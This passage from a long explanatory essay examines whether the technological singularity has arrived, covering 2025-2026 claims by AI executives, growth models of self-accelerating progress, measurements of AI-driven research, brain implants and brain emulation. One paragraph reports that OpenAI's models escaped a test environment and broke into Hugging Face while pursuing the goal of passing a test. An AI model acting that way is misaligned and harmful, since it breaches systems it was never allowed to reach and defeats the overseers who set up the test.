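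Defenders object that the acronym groups together people who disagree. James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, pointed to a long left-wing tradition of the same ideas, and Ozy Brennan argued in the magazine *Asterisk* that the seven movements are much less alike than the label suggests. Yudkowsky, for example, wants governments to stop companies from building the AI that many others under the label want built.

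This history confirms many of the personal connections that Gebru and Torres describe. But shared intellectual roots are weak evidence of what someone believes now, and they cannot show whether superintelligence is possible. The engineering argument does not depend on the history, but it is weak in practice because customers have shown that they want general-purpose systems.

### The word returns

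Altman brought the word "singularity" back into the industry's public language. In January 2025 he posted a six-word story: "near the singularity; unclear which side". In his June essay "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon", the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return, and that takeoff had started. He described AI's help with AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but granted that this was different from a system rewriting its own code without people. He called the process gentle because he expected people to get used to each new wonder quickly.

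A year later, Altman went further, saying on the podcast *Relentless* in July 2026, "We're now, like, in the singularity," according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). He said it was the moment he and his colleagues used to talk about "at the lunch table in a very not-serious way", and that it would be hugely positive for the world. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity and Why Does Sam Altman Say We Are* reports that traders on the prediction market Polymarket then put the chance of OpenAI announcing human-level AI by the end of the year at 11 per cent.

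Altman's remarks came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some people took the break-in as evidence for his claim. Antena 3's *Sam Altman, șeful OpenAI, spune că omenirea a intrat în „singularitatea”* cites an expert interviewed by *Fortune* who disagreed. The models had pursued a goal people gave them, passing a test, and had not chosen their own. This distinction offers limited reassurance, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom's argument about goals requires only that a capable system pursue the goal it has.

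Hassabis was more cautious. He closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". In an interview for Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he said he and his colleagues had debated the line beforehand, and that to him the word "means the era that we're in". That definition makes the singularity's arrival trivially true, since it would fit any period. But he also gave reasons for thinking something new had begun in 2026. AI agents were becoming useful, he said, and AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics.

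In January 2026 Musk said that the singularity had begun. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Two days later Musk repeated his claim in a post, declaring that superintelligence had arrived and welcoming people to the singularity. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) points out that Musk did not say in the post which model he meant or offer any evidence.

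Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes a reader who answered that the teenager had already had 17 years of training. Another reader pointed out that driverless taxis already carry passengers. LeCun's example fits Moravec's expectation that machines would master theorem-proving long before movement and hand-eye coordination.

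Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the fullest statement of the idea in a lecture on 17 October at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok. He published the lecture in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He quoted Vinge's 1993 paper and told the economists that "the singularity is here", meaning that AI had started to speed up science as a whole. He cited proposed solutions to old mathematical problems, viruses that researchers had designed with AI, and AI systems that can run laboratory equipment remotely.

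Clark said that research in most countries had become less productive over the past half-century even as the number of researchers grew, and he expected AI to reverse the decline. He imagined a billion virtual scientists joining the roughly ten million human ones. If each were as productive as a person, the research workforce would grow about a hundredfold. Output would probably grow by much less, because many experiments need scarce equipment or patients, and teams working on the same problem often duplicate each other's findings.

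### What the speakers stand to gain

All four men help run companies whose value depends on what people expect AI to do. Hassabis was speaking at the end of a two-hour product launch. Antena 3 reported that Altman's critics pointed to his financial interest in OpenAI's success. Musk was praising a competitor's work, so his post did little to promote his own models, though belief in superintelligence helps every company that sells AI.

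When Clark gave his lecture, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, probably in November. TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega. "Nie potrafimy jeszcze sobie wyobrazić"* reports that the sale could value the company at up to $2 trillion. 凤凰网's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a Chinese profile of Clark, reports that *Forbes* estimated his fortune at $15.5 billion in September. According to the profile, he left his job as a technology reporter at Bloomberg in 2016, telling a colleague that AI was more important than anything else. So he believed this before AI made him rich, although his wealth now gives him a strong reason to keep believing it.

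Clark acknowledges the conflict and writes that he tries to be clear about his "own culpability". He also calls for stricter rules, which may not be against his interests. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who argued in 2023 that company heads may welcome regulation because it protects them from new competitors. Andreessen invests in AI start-ups, so he has an interest too. Nearly everyone who knows the most advanced systems well has a stake in them, so it makes sense to compare their claims with definitions written before these companies existed.

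### Four definitions

No speaker showed that Good's ultraintelligent machine exists, let alone that it has designed a better one. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) notes that Altman's statement does not confirm even human-level AI, and that current models still depend on objectives, computing infrastructure and training methods that people provide. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be an extraordinary achievement, but in one field, and Alpöge shared the work. METR's measurements at Anthropic suggest that AI already speeds up the research that produces the next model, but Good had in mind a machine that could do all of that research.

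Clark does not seem to think Good's loop has closed. In June 2026 he said that AI might start designing its own successors this decade, and named 2028 when pressed, according to Wisdom of Crowds' *Anthropic's Jack Clark*. In September he signed a paper with the machine-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and 18 others. They reportedly say that no intelligence explosion has happened yet. According to ABC Color's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026), they ask for laws to prevent one and observe that automated processes now write the code used to develop AI, which was not true a year earlier.

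Clark's signature on that paper is consistent with his lecture only if the singularity can begin before an intelligence explosion. The word can be used that way, but this use is closer to the remark about ever faster technical progress that Ulam recalled from his conversation with von Neumann than to Vinge's definition. Vinge's definition requires more than fast technical progress.

The claim is strongest under Vinge's third route, in which a person works so closely with a computer that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent. A mathematician who solves a 167-year-old problem with Claude comes close to this, at least in mathematics. But Vinge also held that people's models of the world would fail beyond the singularity. Clark presented a scenario for the American economy in 2030 in the same lecture in which he quoted this passage. If people can still make useful economic forecasts four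 years ahead, they have not yet reached the singularity as Vinge described it. Altman remarked in his own essay that the world was so far much less strange than one might have expected.

Kurzweil's singularity is a merger of human and machine intelligence, which he dates to 2045. He expects it to involve nanobots in the brain, which nobody has yet. Yet his theory is the most favourable to Altman and Hassabis, because it describes growth as continuous. Altman wrote in 2025 that progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind but is "one smooth curve". If so, the singularity has no particular start date. Announcing it in 2026 is as justified as announcing it in 2036, so the announcement contains very little information.

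Under Hanson's test, the only one with a number, a new growth mode would double the world economy every few weeks or months. According to ABC Color, the International Monetary Fund expects growth of 3.1 per cent in 2026, a rate at which doubling would take about 23 years. In a speech before the Bangkok meetings, the fund's director, Kristalina Georgieva, said that AI could add up to half a percentage point a year if countries handle it well. The full half point would shorten the doubling time to about 20 years.

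Clark's scenario is much bolder. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists modelled an extreme, "singularity-esque" case in which American output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. Clark admitted that the figure sounds absurd. Over four years, output would grow by 9.4 per cent a year and double in almost eight years, or longer if part of the increase is inflation. That is still slower than the 6.3-year doubling time Hanson expected the ordinary industrial economy to reach before any new growth mode began.

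## Does progress speed itself up?

Nearly all of these scenarios include a feedback, in which better technology helps someone or something to improve technology further. The feedback may be strong enough to cause a singularity, or only strong enough for ordinary growth. One equation covers the main possibilities:

d*x*/d*t* = *k* *x*<sup>1+*a*</sup>

Here *x* is the level of technology, measured, for example, in calculations per dollar, *k* sets the initial pace and *a* is the strength of the feedback. Dividing both sides by *x* gives the proportional growth rate, *k* *x*<sup>*a*</sup>.

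- If *a* is zero, the growth rate stays at *k* and *x* grows exponentially.
- If *a* is above zero, the growth rate rises with *x*. Each doubling takes less time than the last, and *x* becomes infinite in a finite time.
- If *a* is below zero, the growth rate falls as *x* rises. Growth never stops, but it slows in proportional terms.

Suppose *x* starts at 1, *k* is 0.1 a year and *a* is 0.5. The solution is *x* = 1/(1 − 0.05*t*)<sup>2</sup>, which becomes infinite after 20 years.

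| Years | *a* = −0.5 | *a* = 0 | *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

After five years the highest curve is only 14 per cent above the lowest, so even slightly noisy data would make them hard to tell apart. Four years before the end, the explosive curve has grown only 25-fold.

Some economists rule out every case except *a* = 0. They reject values above zero because knowledge would become infinite in a finite time, and values below zero because it would have started from nothing at a definite date in the past. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, objected that a model does not have to hold forever to be useful. Newton's law of gravity gives an infinite force at zero distance, which shows where the law stops applying but does not discredit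 it elsewhere.

World population is the best historical example. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to a curve with *a* = 1 and found that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The economist Michael Kremer later proposed that such growth happens because more people make more inventions, which make it possible to feed more people. This feedback worked for centuries, but it broke down as richer families had fewer children. The population has been below the curve since about 1970, and in 2026 it is a little over eight billion.

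AI might restore that link, because anyone with enough hardware can copy a program. Sandberg concluded that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth, and that extremely rapid growth would be likely if minds became cheap to copy.

### The value each writer implies

None of the main writers used this equation with an agreed unit for *x*, but their arguments imply different values of *a*.

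| Forecast or argument | What happens to the growth rate | Implied *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's halving series of 1996 | It doubles each time computing speed doubles | 1 |
| The accelerating case in *AI 2027* | Each doubling takes 10 per cent less time | About 0.15 |
| Kurzweil | It rises because more resources arrive | 0, with *k* rising |
| Hanson | It is steady within a growth mode and jumps between modes | 0, with sudden jumps in *k* |
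| Allen and Greaves's complexity brake | It falls as the problems get harder | Below 0 |
| Modis | It falls towards zero near a ceiling | None, because *x* stops growing |

Moravec also tried to put Vinge's argument into equations. In Sandberg's account, Moravec first assumed that computing speed grows exponentially with the world's stock of knowledge. If unaided humans add knowledge at a steady rate, the result is Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge at a rate proportional to their speed, *a* becomes 1, the same value as in Yudkowsky's series. Moravec thought the exponential assumption far too optimistic, but weaker versions could still give an infinite result.

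Kurzweil discussed these equations with Moravec and Vinge, and doubted that anyone could justify an *a* above zero. He suggested that a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of its size, so its total value grows as *n* log *n*. Growth at that rate is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. However, squaring the logarithm is enough to make it infinite in a finite time.

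In Kurzweil's model, the resources for computing grow exponentially for reasons outside the model. Sandberg asked why these resources should not depend on the growth of knowledge, since a richer world can afford more computers. If they did, Kurzweil's equations would behave as though *a* were above zero. So Kurzweil avoids an infinite result only by leaving out a feedback that his theory makes plausible.

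In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, progress does speed itself up. Once machines have near-human ability, the same money buys more of them as computing gets cheaper, and they make its price fall faster. Sandberg calculated that if price-performance initially doubles every four years, growth becomes infinite after about 5, 11 or 21 years, depending on spending. The 21-year case assumes a hundredth of the spending in the 5-year case, so in this model a smaller budget delays infinite growth but doesn't prevent it.

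These calculations do not show whether *x* measures anything people care about. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion, in which computing power increases without limit, from an intelligence explosion. If a simulated society and its whole environment sped up equally, its members would notice no change, and outsiders would soon be unable to follow what it was doing. A high value of *a* for computing speed therefore does not establish superintelligence.

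### Computing since 2005

Kurzweil's date of 2045 requires the price-performance of computing to improve faster and faster. In 2005 he put its doubling time at about a year. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, examined 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. They found that calculations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years, or about every two years for the processors that AI researchers typically used.

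Over twenty years, price-performance grows by a factor of about a thousand if it doubles every two years, and by a factor of 256 if it doubles every two and a half years. At Kurzweil's rate, it grows by a factor of about a million.

A single product gives a rough check on Kurzweil's forecast that $1,000 would buy 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second in 2025. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card launched that January at $1,999, performs about 10<sup>14</sup> at ordinary precision, or about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> per $1,000. Kurzweil's figure is about 200 times as high. If computing per dollar doubled every two years, it would take about another fifteen years to reach it. AI programs can often use much less precise numbers, which the card processes more than ten times as fast, but even then it falls well short of the forecast.

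Hardware price-performance grew at a roughly steady rate between 2006 and 2021, so *a* was about zero. Kurzweil was right that success would attract more money, and AI companies now spend enormous sums on computing. But so far that money has mainly gone to buying more chips, and it hasn't made the price of computing halve any faster.

Software has improved much faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. GPT-2 is now a very low standard, and gains at the frontier may differ, but the figure helps explain why the debate has moved from chips to software.

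### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of acceleration in the economy as a whole. He defined the singularity as the point at which economic growth passes 20 per cent a year.

His model reaches that point without any increase in the rate of innovation. A typical run in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* assumes that the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10 per cent more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between workers and information capital is 1.25. An elasticity above one means that when capital gets cheaper, firms replace so many workers that capital's share of income rises. As that share approaches 100 per cent, the scarcity of workers matters less, and the growth rate of the whole economy moves closer to that of computing.

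Nordhaus derived six tests from this model. *Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, has since updated three of them and added other measures, with results for July 2026.

| What the model predicts | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Ambiguous | Left out as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Neutral |
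| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Left out because it could move either way |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Positive | Mild or strong evidence on three measures |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | Left out as too hard to measure |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Only two of his six tests were positive, both weakly. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. Capital's share was rising by about half a percentage point a year, which would bring it to 80 per cent around 2100. Information technology's share of capital implied a later date.

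The tests are useful because they measure AI's effect on the economy, which no benchmark can. But extending a trend in a straight line is a poor way to predict when an acceleration will come, since it assumes that the trend will not accelerate. Nordhaus's data also predate most of the progress in large language models, and he admitted that economists do not understand why capital's share has been rising.

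Stanford's researchers follow twelve indicators and compare their recent values with what would be normal if each had stayed near its 2010 level. Two indicators give strong evidence of a transformation, four give mild evidence and six are neutral. The researchers see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

Even the two strong results are weaker evidence than they seem, because capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets are continuing old upward trends. They count as evidence in the test because it compares them with 2010, but neither result shows that the trend has steepened. Output and productivity, where an explosion would have to appear, grew at normal rates.

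One of Stanford's neutral indicators measures how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to capital and how much to labour, across the whole supply chain. If machines could build more machines without people, capital's share would be 100 per cent. That share is flat or slightly falling, so by this measure the factories that make AI's hardware are no closer to running without people.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, gives a more hopeful estimate. He calculates that American productivity rose about 2.7 per cent in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). Officials had cut their estimate of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000, while output kept growing.

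CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* disputes this reading. In the boom of 1995 to 2000, output grew by about 5 per cent a year, well above its normal 3 per cent. After the financial crisis, productivity rose because employers cut labour faster than output fell, or cut it while output grew slowly, and recent figures look more like those from that period. One year of data is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and both 1.4 and 2.7 per cent are far below 20 per cent.

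### Three loops and a threshold

Acceleration could start inside the AI industry long before it appears in national statistics. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes three feedback loops through which AI could improve AI.

| Loop | What AI would take over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Possible gain before physical limits |
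|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | 50 per cent | 10<sup>13</sup>-fold |
| Chip design | Research at companies that design chips and chip-making tools | Many months | 65 per cent | 10<sup>6</sup>-fold |
| Chip production | Mining, building factories and running them | Years | 80 per cent | 10<sup>5</sup>-fold on Earth |

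The authors expect AI to automate the loops in this order, because software work is entirely virtual and robots have improved slowly. If the software loop is weak, an explosion could therefore still happen later, once the chip loop was automated too. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75 per cent for the first two loops together and 90 per cent for all three. These figures are judgements, and they assume that AI has fully automated the work and that regulation or conflict does not interfere.

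In the software loop, once AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling software efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. But discoveries also tend to get harder. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above the threshold of 1.

If *r* is 1.2, doubling the total research makes software 2<sup>1.2</sup>, or 2.3, times as efficient, so the workforce becomes 2.3 times as large. The next doubling requires twice as much new research, which this workforce finishes in 2/2.3, or 87 per cent, of the time the previous one took. If *r* is 0.8, the workforce becomes only 1.7 times as large and the next doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the previous one.

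In the equation at the start of this chapter, this makes *a* equal to 1 − 1/*r*. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates by Epoch that put *r* between 0.8 and 3.5 in several areas of software. They also cite an estimate by Davidson and Tom Houlden of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range covers very different futures. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months:

- With an *r* of 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and the fourth takes about eleven years.
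- With an *r* of 1.2, each takes about 11 per cent less time, and the infinite series ends after about four and a half years.
- With an *r* of 3.6, each takes about 39 per cent less time, and the series ends after fifteen months.

The middle estimate gives almost the same acceleration as *AI 2027*. It is also close enough to 1 that a modest error could reverse the conclusion.

No series of this kind could finish. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* describes accelerating growth as always part of an S-curve. Training delays would matter before growth levelled off. With an *r* of 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, doublings would shrink to three months after about two and a quarter years, when software would be 64 times as efficient. From then on, training a new model would take as long as finding the next doubling. Companies can improve existing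 models without retraining them from scratch, and they could shorten the training runs, so training time would slow progress without setting a fixed limit.

### Whether scarce computing power blocks the loop

The strongest objection is that estimates of *r* may overstate researchers' contribution to progress. For decades, AI companies hired more people and bought more computers at the same time. If much of the progress came from larger experiments, the estimates attribute gains to researchers that also required more chips. A million extra AI researchers sharing the existing chips would then achieve much less than the estimates imply.

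Cunningham and colleagues describe this in terms of complements, inputs that are most useful together. If good ideas and computing power for experiments are strong complements, smarter AIs soon produce more ideas than anyone can test. Progress could be limited in the same way by the chips that run the AI researchers, by training data, and by people if AIs can do only part of the work, for instance because they lack the taste to choose good problems.

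The gap METR found at Anthropic gives a sense of how large this effect might be. Employees reported a twelvefold gain in productivity, but models improved only about twice as fast. If AI speeds up one share of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged, and the two parts happen one after the other, a twofold overall gain means that share is about 55 per cent of the work. Even if AI then did that share instantly, research would be only about 2.2 times as fast as without AI. Real research is less tidy, but the calculation shows why very large gains in coding need not lead to an explosion.

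Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, makes a broader version of the argument in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He expects models to become central to their own development, but with more waste and repetition as companies assign more agents and computing power to a problem. He thinks progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. In the equation, linear progress means an *a* of −1, which is a more pessimistic assumption about the feedback than most sceptics need.

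AI could ease a shortage of chips by helping to design better ones, as in Forethought's second loop, and the income from more capable models could pay for more of them. AIs might also get by with fewer chips by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. But making better chips or more of them depends on factories that take years to build, so relying on either would turn a sudden software explosion into a slower one that involves the whole industry. Limits on power and capital could slow it further.

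In July, METR (2026) published a note by Cunningham and his colleague Parker Whitfill on the possible bottlenecks. They found no overwhelming evidence for any bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Scarce computing power is a good reason to doubt a software explosion, but nobody has measured its effect well enough to rule one out.

### The measurements of 2026

Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, arguing that even complete automation of AI research would not lead to an explosion if new ideas became hard enough to find. They ask instead whether AI can keep accelerating its own progress when people supply no additional labour or computing power.

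Their basic model adds up two effects of better algorithms. Better algorithms may make the next ones easier or harder to find, and they also make AIs more capable, which helps with the search. Each effect is measured as an elasticity, the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. The acceleration sustains itself if the two elasticities add up to more than 1, which is the same as an *a* above zero.

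For example, suppose the direct effect is 0.3, and a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes AIs 1 per cent more capable, which raises the rate of improvement by 0.6 per cent. The total is 0.9, so progress gradually slows. If AIs became useful enough in research to raise the second effect to 0.8, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

In traditional industries, the direct effect is well below 1. Studies of software and AI have also found it too weak to overcome diminishing returns on its own. But Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that feedback from automated research could overcome them. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much research benefits from more capable AIs.

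Cunningham and colleagues estimate this using Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point gain raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that productivity has risen by about 9 per cent per point since coding agents were launched.

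Over 15 points, a gain of 9 per cent a point compounds to 3.6 times the original research productivity, while the threshold of 15 per cent compounds to about 8 times. On these figures, the loop is still below the threshold. But the paper describes the estimate as rough and reports that the effect has been growing. The estimate also depends on employees judging their own productivity, which people often do badly.

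Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later Epoch page, with data to September 2026, gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the pace rose once and then stayed roughly steady. The change came before AI agents did much research, so new training methods are a more likely cause than self-improvement. The index covers only released models, which may be months behind the companies' internal ones.

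Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI, but says of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the estimate.

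This is a large change in six months, but it measures who does the research, not how quickly the research improves AI. Anthropic has also reported no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up is compatible with that, since its confidence interval includes values well below two.

A confirmed doubling would not establish that *a* is above zero, because a new tool can make research twice as fast without making each later doubling faster. Hanson's growth modes are similar in that each combines a sudden jump with steady growth afterwards. Companies have also kept adding chips, so part of any acceleration may come from spending.

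Progress may also be uneven across kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could accelerate quickly at the narrow abilities while improving much more slowly at the broad ones. There would then be an explosion within the AI industry that Nordhaus's tests would not detect, at least for some time.

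### What would settle it

Cunningham and colleagues say three kinds of data would help most: how fast algorithms improve inside AI companies, how those companies divide research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Companies could publish much of this without revealing the advances themselves.

The most direct test would hold the computing budget and human staff fixed while each new generation of AI worked on training methods. A company could record how long each generation took to halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. It would have to check the result on tasks the AI had not practised, to make sure the gains were not confined to one benchmark.

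If the first halving took nine months and *r* was 1.2, the next three would take about 8, 7 and 6 months. If *r* was 0.8, they would take about 11, 13 and 15 months. One fast generation could be luck, but three or four in a row would distinguish these cases fairly well. An *r* very close to 1 would take longer to identify, and by then a company would probably have bought more chips.

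## Will people merge, be copied or be left behind?

Self-accelerating AI research would not by itself determine who lives in the post-human era. Kurzweil's merger requires a brain-computer link fast enough for the machine to become part of a person's thinking and safe enough for healthy people to want it. Hanson's economy of copied minds requires engineers to scan and run a human brain before other software can do the same work for less. Moravec's scenario requires only machines that can do every job and carry on enough of human culture to count as heirs. Yudkowsky's disaster requires an AI with the wrong goals to get so far ahead that nobody can stop it. Only Kurzweil's and Hanson's scenarios therefore depend on progress in neuroscience.

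### What brain implants can do

A brain-computer interface records the activity of neurons and translates it into commands for a machine. The best-known maker is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016. Vance writes in *The Merge* that Musk thinks Neuralink's first patient may point to a future in which humans and machines merge.

Neuralink's surgical robot inserts flexible threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the part of the brain that controls the hands and arms. When the patient tries to move a hand, software uses the signals to move a cursor. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which summarises the company's published figures. By November it had more than 30, as Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. By then, US regulators had also let it start a pivotal trial, the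 kind that can support an application to sell a device.

Engineers measure the speed of a brain-computer link in bits per second, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. A person using a mouse conveys 8 to 10 bits a second. Several Neuralink participants have reached that range, and one exceeded it in his first week. This is only a tenth of the speed Vinge had in mind for stroke victims in 1993, but the links already help people who cannot move.

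Some participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. In 2023, teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, decoded attempted speech at 62 and 78 words a minute from people who could no longer speak intelligibly. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute.

These implants restore abilities that people have lost. Neuralink has tested its device only on people with serious neurological conditions, and no published trial shows a brain implant giving a healthy person a new ability. The nearest case is that of Kevin Warwick, a British engineer who had electrodes implanted in a nerve in his arm in 2002 and learned to sense the distance of objects through an ultrasonic detector. This added slightly to his senses but did not improve his thinking.

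In November 2026 one participant in Neuralink's speech trial used his implant to command Grok, an AI agent that performs tasks on a computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that the system is a prototype whose speed and accuracy Neuralink has not published. This use is closer to dictation than to a merger, because the implant transmits the request and Grok carries it out.

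Kurzweil expects a much closer connection between brains and computers in the 2030s, but this would need many more electrodes. In the 1980s researchers could record from perhaps five neurons at once, and implanted arrays now usually record from up to about 1,000, according to *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Max Schons, a physician who studies brain emulation. The number has doubled about every five years. At this pace, it would take more than eighty years to reach one in every thousand of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

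More electrodes also do more damage, since every thread displaces tissue. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a possible way to avoid this: surgeons would lay living neurons on the surface of the brain and let them grow into it. The patent does not show that the method works.

### Nanobots in the blood

Kurzweil's nanobots would reach the brain through the bloodstream, and researchers have demonstrated parts of this. In people, the company Synchron has passed a mesh tube with 16 electrodes through a vein in the neck into a large blood vessel beside the motor cortex, where it picks up signals that can control a computer. But the tube is about 8 millimetres wide, roughly a thousand times the width of a capillary.

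Researchers have gone further in mice. In 2018 a team injected tubes of folded DNA that opened on reaching a tumour and released a clotting agent, which blocked the tumour's blood supply. In 2025 Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT attached wireless devices smaller than a cell to immune cells. The cells carried the devices from the blood into an inflamed part of the brain, where the devices stimulated nearby neurons.

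The MIT result shows that electronics can enter a brain without surgery, which makes Kurzweil's route less fanciful than it looked in 2005. His nanobots would also have to record from neurons and communicate with a computer, and billions of them would have to work for years without harming a healthy person. Nobody has shown a device of that size doing all this in any animal.

### Copying a brain

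Sandberg and Bostrom set out the steps of emulation in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008):

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each one in enough detail to show the synapses, the connections between neurons. This destroys the brain.
2. **Reconstruction.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and works out which others it connects to. People correct the mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.
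3. **Simulation.** A computer runs equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and connects the whole network to a simulated or robotic body.

The roadmap also distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which produces them through the same internal process. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably invent something, whereas an emulation would remember the event or know that it didn't.

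Brain scanning has progressed furthest in the fruit fly. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 125 million connections. Maps of larger brains still cover only a tiny part of them.

| Animal | Neurons | How many times more a human brain has | Largest detailed map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 166,000, including the nerve cord | About 520,000 | Complete |
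| Mouse | 70 million | About 1,200 | One cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | – | One cubic millimetre, 0.00007 per cent of the brain |

Even the human sample is unfinished. Zanichelli and colleagues report that people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

A brain map cannot be run as a simulation without assumptions about how its neurons behave. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned an earlier map of a female fly's brain into a working model. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses. When they activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the model reproduced activity that real flies show when feeding. This is impressive given such crude assumptions, but the team had silenced most of the virtual brain, and the model could not fly or learn.

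In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have connected a complete fly brain emulation to a virtual body, and said it would emulate a mouse within two years. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that Eon had published the brain model, which came from Shiu's work, but not the new connection to the body. After the male fly map appeared in September, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of those he could check did not depend on a working link from the fly's senses to its movements. One hobbyist admitted that his fly had learned a single track and hardly used its vision.

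Critics of emulation often mention the worm *C. elegans*. Scientists have had a wiring diagram of its 302 neurons since 1986, yet there is "still no convincing digital worm", as Schons phrases the critics' objection in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. He answers that the worm is unusually hard to record from because it wriggles. That explains part of the delay, but a wiring diagram also leaves out a lot, including how strongly each connection acts.

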